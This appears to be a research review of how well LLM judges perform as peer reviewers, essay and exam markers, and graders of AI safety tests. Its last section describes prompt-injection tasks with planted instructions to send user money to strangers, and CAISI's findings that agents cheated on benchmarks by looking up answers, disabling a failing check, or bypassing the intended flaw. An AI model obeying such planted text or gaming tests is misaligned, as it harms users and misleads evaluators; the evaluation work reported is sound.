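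In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the text of papers without the images, and every model sometimes criticised the figures anyway. For example, DeepReviewer-14B, a model trained for reviewing, wrote that a paper's Figure 8 lacked clear axis labels, and Qwen3-32B wrote that the examples in two figures were not diverse enough.

The two findings are compatible. Comments on unseen figures were rare, at fewer than 0.05 per paper, which is within the range that Duarte and colleagues found for all false claims by AI reviewers. Duarte and colleagues also counted only claims that clearly contradicted the paper, whereas Deng and colleagues counted any comment that required seeing a figure, even if it was true. Figure 8 may really have had poor labels, in which case the comment was unsupported but correct by luck.

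Duarte and colleagues' definition also excluded misinterpretations and errors of reasoning, which they told the judge to excuse because a person may legitimately misread a paper. This probably lowered the count for both kinds of reviewer. It may also explain why respondents at AAAI-26 thought AI reviews made more technical errors, since a misread equation would annoy an author but might not count as a false claim under this definition. The counts are per review, so a reviewer who makes few specific claims will make few false ones. Duarte and colleagues suggest that the AI reviews may have been more cautious and superficial.

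Error counts for human reviewers vary far more. Deng and colleagues used language models to find criticisms that authors had explicitly rejected, then to decide who was right based on the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the discussion. By this method, 37% of human reviews contained at least one incorrect opinion. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts checked 1,161 reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference against the papers and found only 20 false or unsupported claims.

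| Study | Reviews | What counted as an error | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte and colleagues | Human | A clear contradiction of the paper | A language model | 0.32 per review |
| Duarte and colleagues | AI | The same | A language model | 0.03–0.17 per review |
| Deng and colleagues | AI | A comment on an unseen figure | Language models | Under 0.05 per paper |
| Deng and colleagues | Human | A criticism that the authors disputed and the meta-review seemed to reject | Language models | In 37% of reviews |
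| Lin and colleagues | Human | A claim that is false or unsupported by the paper | Two experts | 20 in 1,161 reviews |

The 37% is the least reliable of these figures because it depends on telling false criticisms from ones the authors merely disliked, and meta-reviews seldom settle each point. When doctoral students checked the models' decisions in a sample of 50 papers, they agreed with 80% of the decisions for accepted papers but only 50% for rejected papers. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the students, who may have sided with the reviewers once they knew a paper had been rejected. The models may equally have sided with authors who argued well. Many of the real errors were misunderstandings or overlooked details, which Duarte and colleagues' definition was likely to exclude.

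Different definitions don't explain the gap between the other two studies of human reviews. At a rate of 0.32 false claims per review, Lin and colleagues' experts would have found about 370, and their definition was, if anything, broader. Either the experts missed most of the false claims, which may happen when checking a claim depends on one table in a long appendix, or the model used by Duarte and colleagues counted too many. Duarte and colleagues report only that its verdicts were "largely accurate" in a manual check. The reviews also came from different conferences and years.

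The evidence does not settle whether AI or human reviewers make more false claims. Settling it would require applying one definition of a false claim to both kinds of review, with people checking the papers. The evidence does show that human reviews are a poor standard of truth. If the rate of 0.32 is right, up to a third of human reviewers could be violating ICLR's rule as literally written.

Deng and colleagues also scored, from 1 to 5, how well reviews agreed with the human opinions that had passed their filter. Human reviewers scored 3.55 when compared with one another. GPT-5.2 scored 0.36 higher and Gemini 3 Pro 0.14 higher, while most of the smaller models scored lower. But GPT-5.2's reviews agreed almost as well with the opinions the filter had rejected. With comments on figures left out, it scored 3.89 against the accepted opinions and 3.80 against the rejected ones, while people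 scored 3.55 and 3.08. GPT-5.2 may make the same mistakes as poor reviewers, or it may raise so many points that some match any list of opinions. Some of the rejected opinions may also have been right.

### Planted errors in 30 preprints

Planting errors in papers avoids having to decide which of an AI reviewer's criticisms are true. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered ones. An altered copy usually had four errors, one each in a citation, a number, the mathematics and the general argument, and there were 357 errors in total.

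The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. In one abstract, 14 dwarf galaxies became 140. Another paper reported a 200-fold speed-up from 13 hours, or about 4 minutes, and the altered copy gave 6 minutes. In a third, a cited upper limit became a lower limit.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested twelve reviewing systems. Some received a single sentence asking for a referee's report, and others received 978 lines of instructions on what to check. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and fetch papers. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines several models with compulsory checks by computer algebra, code and retrieval of the cited papers.

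| System | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 29% | 34% |
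| Claude Code, detailed instructions | 61% | 73% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% |

Two small open models trained for reviewing, OpenReviewer-8B and PaperAudit-Bench, caught less than 3% of errors in either field, so a model can evidently write fluently in the style of a review without checking the paper.

The instructions mattered as much as the tools. With the one-sentence prompt on the astrophysics papers, Claude Code read each paper and replied without writing any scripts. With the detailed prompt, it wrote 21 scripts and caught 91% of the numerical errors. It caught only 27% of the citation errors, and it never fetched a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical, which was required to fetch cited papers, caught 47%. Skepthical did not have this advantage on the machine learning papers, probably because the models had already been trained on much of the cited work.

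The clean copies were used to measure false alarms. One model extracted the definite objections from each review, leaving out tentative ones, and other models and software checked them. On astrophysics papers, fewer than 9% of the objections were clearly false for every system except the two small open models. Excluding those two, six of the nine systems stayed below 10% on machine-learning papers, and the other three, which were the single models with detailed instructions, ranged from 11.5% to 22.7%.

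These rates are shares of objections, so they can rise while the number of false alarms falls. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections with the short prompt, 12 of them false (9%), and 69 with the detailed prompt, 9 of them false (13%). Both prompts still produced 0.6 to 0.8 false objections per paper, several times the rate that Duarte and colleagues found for AI reviewers. GPT-5.5 may have made more specific claims than the models Duarte and colleagues studied, and Zubeldia and colleagues recalculated numbers and equations instead of looking only for plain contradictions.

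Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. An editor would therefore benefit from having someone check a reported mathematical error before acting on it.

The low false-alarm rates for general objections are less certain than the detection rates. Judges agreed closely on whether a review had caught a planted error (correlations of 0.90 or more) because they had a list of the errors. They had no such list for deciding whether an objection to a clean copy was false, and they agreed less (correlations between 0.32 and 0.58). Doubtful objections did not count as false. Skepthical's mathematics module also checked the mathematical objections, including Skepthical's own, which may have biased the results in its favor. People checked the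 detection verdicts on one paper and none of the false-alarm verdicts.

No human reviewers took the test, so it cannot show whether catching 70% of such errors is better or worse than human reviewers usually do. The test also used errors that a careful reader can verify. It did not cover judgments of a paper's originality or importance, the area where respondents at AAAI-26 most often found the AI reviews weak.

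### Catching false claims in reviews

A conference could use another language model to check human and AI reviews for false claims. Lin and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite sentences in human reviews to make false claims about the paper, for example by changing a number or crediting a result to the wrong method. They then had other models classify each review by whether it contained such a claim.

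Models without special training did badly on whole reviews. GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the altered reviews, but only 55% of the reviews it flagged were altered, which implies it flagged about 73% of the untouched ones. It did better on single sentences, where it caught 73% of the false claims and 70% of its flags were right. Qwen3-32B, after training on thousands of altered reviews, caught 85% of the altered reviews, and 96% of its flags were right.

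A model trained on artificial errors may learn to detect signs of editing instead of false claims. Lin and colleagues partly ruled this out by showing that the results barely changed when other models made the alterations. The 1,161 real reviews, in which experts had found 20 false claims, provided a better test.

| Detector | False claims caught | Other reviews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 of 20 | 29.5% |
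| Qwen3-32B, trained on altered reviews | 20 of 20 | 22.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 of 20 | 0.3% |

Only 20 of the 272 reviews flagged by the trained detector were real cases, so more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. It could still save work, because a person would read 272 reviews instead of 1,161. About 17 of Claude Opus 4.7's 20 flags were right. With so few real cases, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 97%, but the result is much more encouraging than GPT-5.2's on the altered reviews.

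Claude's result is also some evidence for the lower of the conflicting counts. If the experts had overlooked hundreds of false claims, a capable detector should have flagged many reviews outside their list, but Claude flagged almost none. However, Claude and the experts may have missed the same subtle errors.

Lin and colleagues inspected 200 of the trained detector's flags in a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed only 11. In some of the others, the reviewer had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper, sometimes to criticise it. A detector that compares the claim with the evidence will find a mismatch, but the error came from the paper. Someone has to establish who made the claim before accusing the reviewer.

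### Claims about code

Studies of AI code reviewers also need to distinguish invented faults from fair but unwelcome comments. If the code never contacts a database, an AI reviewer invents a fault when it warns of SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. A request for more tests may be just as unwelcome, but it can be fair. Counting how often developers ignore comments would not separate the two.

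The hardest case is a warning about a database query that does exist. The query's safety may depend on whether a function elsewhere cleans the input, and the reviewer may not have seen that function. A developer can often find out by running the attack, but reviewers of most scientific papers have no such test.

Many development teams also run static-analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without executing it. These tools raise false alarms too. If an AI reviewer receives a tool's warning and repeats it with a fluent explanation, the developer seems to have a second opinion, but it rests on the same analysis. The reviewer adds evidence only if it traces the input through the code or runs a test. Claude Code's behaviour with the one-sentence prompt shows that giving a reviewer the means to do this is not enough, so a developer who relies on the second opinion should ask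 for the trace or the test result.

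## Studies of automated marking of student work

No objective test shows whether an essay deserves 62 or 68, so researchers compare automated marks with those of human markers, who also disagree with one another. An automated marker can give a wrong mark without inventing anything, for example by treating a small slip as a serious error. It can also give the right mark but describe a fault that isn't in the student's work. Most studies would miss this second problem because they measure only the marks.

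### University essays

OpRaise's May 2026 report, *AI in University Assessment*, compares human and automated marks on 761 psychology essays. The essays came from 125 student volunteers at three British universities, who had submitted them for real assessments between 2022 and 2025. Each essay already had a moderated human mark out of 100.

The team had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the essays. It tried 27 prompts per model, varying the detail of the marking criteria, the information about the usual spread of marks, and how the model had to reason. It used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The table compares the combined marks with the human ones. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

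| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

Across all the essays, the combined marks fell in the same band as the human mark about 44% of the time. OpRaise's summary gives the range of band agreement as 35–65%.

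Most British degree bands are only ten marks wide. If essays were spread evenly across a band, a difference of five marks would put about half of them in a different band, so two human markers who differed by that much would do no better than this. OpRaise had no second human mark for each essay, so it could not make the comparison directly. It judged that the kappa at Cambridge was close to what two human essay markers would reach, and that the kappas at the other two universities were below that level.

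The universities also supplied different kinds of work. According to Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026), Cambridge's essays came from invigilated exams, Manchester Metropolitan's were coursework, and Nottingham's were a mixture. The type of assessment may therefore explain some of the gap between universities. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues found in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) that results in physics depended heavily on whether models were marking structured questions, essays or plots. OpRaise recommends that universities test any system on their own assessments before using it.

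All three models gave marks closer to the middle than the human markers did. On average, they gave several marks fewer to an essay with a human mark of 75 and several more to one with a human mark of 50. A second human marker would probably show some of this pattern too, because an exceptionally high mark often reflects a generous marker as well as a good essay. But the models' marks were also less spread out overall, with 0.47 to 0.82 times the spread of the human marks.

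If a model ranked essays perfectly and gave the right average of 60, but halved each mark's distance from that average, an essay worth 75 (a First) would receive 67.5 (an Upper Second). A university could correct this by stretching the marks. However, OpRaise's combined marks also ranked the essays differently from the human marks, with rank correlations between 0.36 and 0.65, and stretching would widen the gaps between essays in the wrong order.

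The models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more linking words. These effects were small, and the largest was for vocabulary. Human marks were almost unrelated to any of these features, so the higher marks were probably not just a result of better students writing this way.

Repeating the marking did not reveal these problems. When the models re-marked 100 essays over five days, 99% of Gemini's marks were identical, as were 98% of Claude's and 84% of GPT-5.4's. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people. At least two of the three chose the same degree band for over 99% of the essays. A student who appealed and had the same model mark the essay again would usually get the same mark, whether or not it was fair.

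In a study from August 2026, William Kay of Cardiff University and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria, using four kinds of prompt. The automated marks were usually higher on average than the human ones, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*. This need not conflict with OpRaise's findings, because a model that pulls marks towards the middle will raise most marks when most of the essays deserve less than a middling one.

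### Two exams with two human graders each

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) had a better human standard. Two people had independently graded every submission to a practical computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35, and the average for each pair of graders ranged from 0.85 to 3.55.

The researchers tried 171 combinations of models and prompts and compared each result with the average of the two human totals. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by an average of 1.64 points.

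Comparing 1.64 directly with 2.61 makes the model look more accurate relative to human graders than it is, because averaging two graders' marks cancels some of their errors. If graders' errors are independent and similar in size, a third human grader would differ from the average by about 2.26 points. Habibullah and colleagues allowed for this effect in a separate comparison and found that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still more accurate than a human grader, GPT-5.5 was about as accurate, and Claude Opus 5 was less accurate.

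These results are much better than OpRaise's, probably in part because the models received a reference solution and a list of what earned points. Without the reference solution, a cheaper Gemini model's marks went from averaging 1.8 points too low to averaging 3.3 points too high.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more for some models. The standard prompt described the model as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. A second version described it as "harsh" and instructed it to award the lowest defensible score to incomplete or faulty work and to "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

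| Model | Average error, standard prompt | Average error, harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.49 | 20.29 |

With the harsh prompt, 14 of the 17 open-weight models were off by at least 8 points, and larger models were not reliably more accurate. The human graders gave an average of about 26 points, but Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gave an average of 5.75, and Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave almost every student zero.

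Habibullah and colleagues then varied the parts of the prompt separately. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" made little difference while the other two sentences remained. The sentence about partial credit alone made Llama and Mistral stop awarding points. That sentence contradicts the marking scheme, which gives partial credit, but a teacher could easily write it without expecting such an effect.

On a machine-learning exam taken by 1,038 other students, the harsh prompt increased the errors of ten of the 17 models and reduced those of seven. Most of the models had been too generous on this exam, and the harsh wording offset that. A lenient prompt reduced GPT-5.4's average error from 4.69 to 2.69 points on the first exam but increased it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the second, which had a scale of about 65 points. A teacher who finds a prompt that works well on one exam therefore has to check it again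 on the next.

Some of the wrong marks came with sound reasons. In two sets of results that the researchers annotated by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions with a score of zero had rationales that listed partial credit. A student could notice the error by reading the rationale, but it would go undetected if a script collected only the score. In Liu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, the auditor of research packages also gave scores that did not match its findings.

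Habibullah and colleagues largely solved the problem by giving five small models a little extra training on about 3,900 graded answers from the two exams. All five then did at least as well as a human grader, and harsh prompts changed their average error by no more than 0.32 points. The training required human marks, but a model trained on one exam also improved on the other, so a department might not need to grade thousands of answers for every new exam.

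### Help and harm in a proof-based course

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied marks and feedback in an undergraduate course at the boundary of economics and computer science. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a system based on OpenAI's o3-mini each marked all 30 students' answers to a proof question with five connected parts, and could comment on each answer. In the automated system, two copies of o3-mini independently produced marks and feedback, and a third copy chose between them.

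The assistants and the system each chose one category from a rubric for the quality of the solution and another for the quality of the writing. The table shows how often they chose the same category.

| What they marked | Graduate and undergraduate assistants | Graduate assistant and o3-mini | Undergraduate assistant and o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution, all parts | 87% | 67% | 63% |
| Solution, last part | 93% | 33% | 33% |
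| Writing, all parts | 95% | 82% | 79% |
| Writing, last part | 93% | 63% | 60% |

When o3-mini disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but marked it too harshly by the course's standards. It also penalised students for leaving out steps the course did not require and for using a different proof from the instructor's. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that assistants used more discretion when an early mistake affected later parts, which would explain the low agreement on the last part.

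When the two human assistants disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. Agreement with an assistant is therefore an imperfect measure of whether a mark is correct, and o3-mini may have been right in some cases where it disagreed with an assistant. The study covers one question in one course, and o3-mini is an old model by current standards.

Thirteen other assistants from the course ranked the comments without knowing who had written them. The options also included writing new feedback from scratch. In the 81 rankings where both human assistants had commented, the model's feedback came first 28 times, more often than any other option. But it came last 23 times, and the graduate assistants' feedback had a slightly better average position.

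Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that assistants preferred the model's feedback to starting from scratch when at least one person had also commented. The assistants' first choices support this, but their average rankings give weaker support, because writing from scratch ranked slightly higher on average than using the model's feedback when only one person had commented.

Opinion was so divided because the usefulness of the model's comments depended on the quality of the proof. The assistants found the comments detailed and useful as a starting point when a proof had serious errors. When a proof was mostly correct, they complained that the comments were too long and included requests for explanations that the student did not need to give. An assistant could therefore get most of the benefit by using the tool only for weak answers, but would first have to read the answers to find the weak ones.

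### False statements in feedback

Most of the harsh marks in the proof course came from disagreement about how many points to deduct for a real mistake, so correcting them requires a clearer marking standard. Invented faults need a different check, because a marker that understands the standard perfectly still misleads the student if it describes an error that is not in the work.

Neither Mahinpei and colleagues nor OpRaise counted invented faults. OpRaise held focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students, who struggled to tell human feedback from automated feedback when both were the same length. This shows that the automated feedback was convincing, but not that it was true. Without a length limit, the models wrote three to eight times as much as the human markers, which gave them more chances to make false statements.

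In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, described earlier, roughly 1.5% of the comments were invented faults. This is the best count, but the rate may not apply to essays or to newer models.

A second marker who grades the work without seeing the feedback can catch a wrong mark but not an invented criticism. Catching that requires comparing the feedback with the work, which the student is well placed to do. Students will usually notice criticism of a paragraph that does not exist, but they may accept a false claim about a theory or proof they are still learning.

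### Texas: automated scores and human rescoring

Texas has used automated scoring for written answers in its state school tests since December 2023. The scoring engine is not a generative language model. It measures features such as grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning, then predicts the score a person would give. Because it writes no text, it cannot invent a fault in written feedback, though it can still give a wrong score. This difference is more important than the one state officials cite, which is that the engine does not learn from one response to the next. That is also true of most language models in everyday use.

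According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, an automated scoring engine alone scored about 72% of 9.7 million reading and writing responses in spring 2024. People scored the rest, and their scores replaced the engine's. The state sent them a random sample of about 10%, responses with unusual features, and responses with low-confidence scores from the engine.

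The human scorers marked the random sample without seeing the engine's scores, so it gives a real estimate of the engine's accuracy. On short answers, the engine matched the final human score 87.1% of the time, while two human readers agreed with each other 84.8% of the time. This comparison slightly favours the engine, because an expert had settled any disagreement between two readers before the score became final. On essays, which were scored on one scale from 0 to 4 and another from 0 to 6, the engine differed from the human score by at least two points in 7–13% of cases.

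*STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the state received 64,489 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 in 2025 and 2,758 in 2024. People did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had originally assigned 58% of those scores and people 42%.

About 21% of the rescoring requests in Texas led to a higher score, but this is not the error rate of the state's scoring because schools choose which tests to challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that a school district pays $50 for each test whose score does not change, which is a good reason to send only the tests most likely to gain points. In Dallas, which submitted more than 5,100 tests, 34% of the scores went up.

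The figure also includes only increases. Two readers disagreed on about 15% of short answers in 2024, so rescoring would raise some scores through ordinary human variation, even if nothing in particular was wrong with the first scores.

Another figure is misleading in the opposite direction. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that rescoring changed the scores of fewer than 0.5% of all written responses on the reading tests. Most responses were never rescored, so the figure leaves out their errors.

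The 58% also doesn't show whether the engine was better or worse than people. The engine scored 72% of all responses in 2024, so if that share stayed similar, its scores were under-represented among the corrections. But people received the responses that were hardest for the engine to score, and the state has not said how many of the challenged scores came from each source.

The increase in requests is weak evidence that scoring got worse. Corrections doubled while requests tripled, so the success rate fell from about 30% to 21%. Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that more districts had learned about automated scoring and the right to challenge it. The state argues that scoring every essay by hand would require four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year.

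About 27,200 students received extra credit after a separate review in 2026. The Texas Tribune reports that the review covered very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, and that the engine had scored none of them, so the review has no bearing on the engine's accuracy.

### How a teacher found a scoring fault in Massachusetts

In 2025 a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's state school tests. According to Boston.com's article *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some students' scores did not fit their essays and told the school's principal and district leaders. An assistant superintendent then re-marked three of the essays. Two scores were off by one or two points, and the third essay, which had received 0 out of 7, deserved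 a 6.

The state learned of the fault because it lets districts examine preliminary results before they become final. Its testing contractor investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the state resolved the issue by early August.

In Massachusetts, human scorers read 10% of the essays in grades 3 to 8 after the computer has scored them, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's education department (DESE). In grade 10, the computer and a person both score every essay.

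The 10% check may have missed the fault because so few essays were affected. If those essays were spread evenly, they would have made up about 140 of the roughly 75,000 that human scorers read. Errors this rare would hardly change the average agreement between people and the computer. A rule that flagged every large difference between the two scores would have been more likely to catch them. The teacher had a further advantage, because someone who knows a student's usual work will notice an implausible zero.

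### Combining human and automated comparisons

The most favourable evidence for automated marking comes from comparing pieces of writing instead of marking each one separately. No More Marking, a British company, runs assessments in which teachers read two pieces and choose the better one. It combines thousands of these choices into a single scale, on which a piece scores higher if teachers preferred it to strong pieces.

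No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that when the company first asked language models to mark pieces of writing directly, the models made "baffling errors" and often disagreed with people. Asking them to compare two pieces worked much better. Comparison also avoids the middling marks that OpRaise found, because a judge who must choose between two essays cannot call both average.

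Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that the first large trial, in March 2025, used writing by 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12 from 44 schools. The AI agreed with 81% of the teachers' 3,640 comparisons. In the company's previous assessment of the same age group, human judges had agreed with one another 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the AI came fairly close to the human level.

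According to No More Marking, the 81% is how often the piece a teacher chose was higher on a scale built beforehand, mostly from AI comparisons. A scale built from many comparisons is more stable than any one of them, so a single AI choice would probably match teachers less often. Choosing the better of two pieces is also easier than deciding whether an essay deserves a First, especially when the pieces differ greatly in quality.

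No More Marking's *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the company had used the method on nearly half a million pieces of writing by students aged 5 to 16. Schools can choose what share of the comparisons the AI makes. Use on this scale is strong evidence that the method is practical, but the accuracy figures come from the company that sells it.

The human comparisons are useful even when the AI makes most of the decisions, because they show where it differs from teachers. Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking argues that people should read those disagreements instead of relying on the overall agreement rate. In Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, she says she would prefer a model with 80% agreement to one with 95% that was judging length. Students would soon discover that longer essays scored higher, and agreement would fall. Researchers found a similar weakness in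 an earlier automated marker, getting its top mark by writing the same paragraph 37 times.

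## How laboratories and public institutes check the judges they use to test AI models

Developers and public institutes test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for bad behaviour, such as lying or helping with fraud. Many of these tests produce a transcript of everything the model wrote, each tool it used and what the tool returned. A transcript can exceed a hundred messages, so testers often have an LLM judge read it first. If the judge is too lenient, an unsafe model can look safe.

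### Two judges in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by AI safety institutes and similar public bodies, including those of Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. A large commercial model and a smaller open one, both acting as agents, each attempted 156 tasks in English and in translation into eight other languages.

The tasks tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group consisted of harmless tasks that were easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a set of tweets when one contained a password.

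Two other models acted as judges. Judge C was a large commercial model, and Judge D was a smaller open one that its developer says supports only English. Each judge read the task and the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, then chose an outcome that counted as a pass or a fail. People from the institutes labelled the same transcripts.

Judge C disagreed with the human labels on 15–36% of transcripts, depending on the language, and Judge D on 23–41%. These rates leave out transcripts that people could not assess, for example because a tool had broken. The national teams gave separate figures for the languages they studied:

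| Language | Fraud, Judge C | Fraud, Judge D | Leaks, Judge C | Leaks, Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12% | 16% | 20% | 34% |
| French | 10% | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| Korean | 9% | 16% | 25% | 28% |
| Hindi | 27% | 44% | 25% | 52% |
| Kiswahili | 30% | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 34% | 45% | 52% | 65% |

In Farsi, the overall rates of disagreement with people were 22% for Judge C and 27% for Judge D. In Telugu, both judges disagreed with people on 35–40% of transcripts. The Mandarin figures for both judges and the Hindi figures for Judge D are too high to be consistent with the overall ranges. The most likely reason is that some teams counted transcripts that people could not assess.

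People passed only about 35% of the Kiswahili transcripts, so a judge that failed every transcript without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. Judge C disagreed with them 38% of the time and judge D 42%, though leaving out the transcripts that people could not assess would raise the 35% somewhat. In English, where people passed about 40% of the transcripts, both judges disagreed with them much less often than 40% of the time.

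### What the judges got wrong

Seah and colleagues describe three common kinds of error. In the first, the judge misread the task. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified it as harmless. In the second, the judge understood the task but excused the agent's behaviour. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as partial compliance, but some judges counted it as a pass. In the third, the verdict contradicted the judge's reasoning. One judge noted that the agent had started the harmful task, but recorded an "outright refusal".

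The French team pointed out that the judges did not need to decide whether a task was malicious, because the testers already knew. It wrote a new prompt that had the judges assess only the agent's conduct. This should remove many errors of the first kind, though the team tried it only as a proof of concept. The general lesson is to give a judge every fact the testers already know.

Language also affected verdicts on the same behaviour. In one task, the agent had to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a payment code. Human annotators judged that both agents carried out the fraud completely in English and in Telugu, but Judge D failed the English version and passed the Telugu one.

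The judges were usually more lenient than people, which in safety testing means that they missed faults. But when the Japanese team compared one judge's pass rates with the human ones on English tasks about leaks, it found large errors in both directions. On tasks with a planted instruction, people passed 84% of one agent's transcripts and the judge passed 28%. On the harmless tasks without one, people passed 28% of the other agent's transcripts and the judge passed 72%. Combining the two groups would offset these errors and make the judge look far more accurate than it was on either.

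The error rates also depended on which agent the judge was assessing. On the Kiswahili fraud tasks, Judge C disagreed with people on 19.5% of the larger agent's transcripts and 40.3% of the smaller agent's. For Judge D, the figures were 22.1% and 53.2%. The Kenyan team attributes the difference to the smaller agent's ambiguous and unfinished responses. Correcting both agents' scores with the same error rates would distort the comparison between them, as it did in Fiedler's experiment with biology questions.

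The human labels are an imperfect standard. Annotators disagreed about borderline tasks, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, so some of the discrepancy reflects reasonable differences of opinion. The labels also may not be independent of the judges. Seah and colleagues say that annotators could refer to the judges' verdicts, but also that the organisers kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing anyone. If annotators did consult the verdicts, some probably adjusted their labels to agree with them, and the true rate of disagreement would be higher than the reported one.

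In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, two more agents tried to solve hacking puzzles by finding a hidden string of text called a flag. The analysts reported hallucinations in 66% of one agent's transcripts and 76% of the other's, and in almost half of the successful attempts. These figures seem too high, because the examples include an agent that wrote, "I will try picoCTF{lights} as a long shot." The agent said it was guessing, so this is not a false statement, and counting such guesses as hallucinations would put hallucinations in much ordinary problem-solving.

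### Searching transcripts for cheating

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses LLM judges to find out whether agents cheat in its tests. A score from an automatic test means little if the agent looked up the answer. In late 2025 CAISI searched its old transcripts with several reviewer models and found a small number of successful cases:

- On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found the answer online three times and o3 once.
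- On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair real software faults, o3 twice looked up a later version of the code in which someone had already made the repair.
- On the same benchmark, o4-mini passed the tests on five tasks without properly fixing the fault. In one case it disabled the check that was failing.
- On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a particular security flaw to cause a set effect on a target server, several models caused the effect without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, made a server unresponsive by flooding it with random data.

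People confirmed each of these successes, so the list should contain few false alarms, though CAISI acknowledges that its tool may have missed other successes. CAISI also found many unsuccessful attempts, such as guessing the flag. It describes human confirmation only for the successes, so the counts of attempts are less certain.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how staff began with deliberately "overzealous" reviewers, because a person can discard a false alarm but will never see a case that the reviewer missed. Staff made some reviewers overzealous by giving them a very simple rule, such as flagging every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the expected one. They then read the flagged transcripts and tightened the rules.

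Several changes reduced the false alarms:

- The reviewers received the intended solution. Puzzle designers hide flags in many different ways, and without the solution the reviewers often mistook a legitimate method for a shortcut.
- The reviewers learned whether the agent had succeeded, which they had struggled to infer from the transcript.
- Each set of instructions included examples of what not to flag as well as what to flag.
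- CAISI rewrote the rules given to the agents. One rule on CVE-Bench had forbidden agents to look up any further details of a flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download and inspect the program's source code.

The last change matters because a reviewer that enforces a badly written rule will report real violations that nobody minds. In Kong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 similarly rejected proofs over harmless omissions.

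CAISI also made human checking faster. Each reviewer model lists the numbers of the messages that support its finding, so a person can go straight to them. The staff store their decisions and reuse them to test later versions of the tool. They also combine the scores of several reviewer models and treat differences between the scores as a sign that a rule is unclear.

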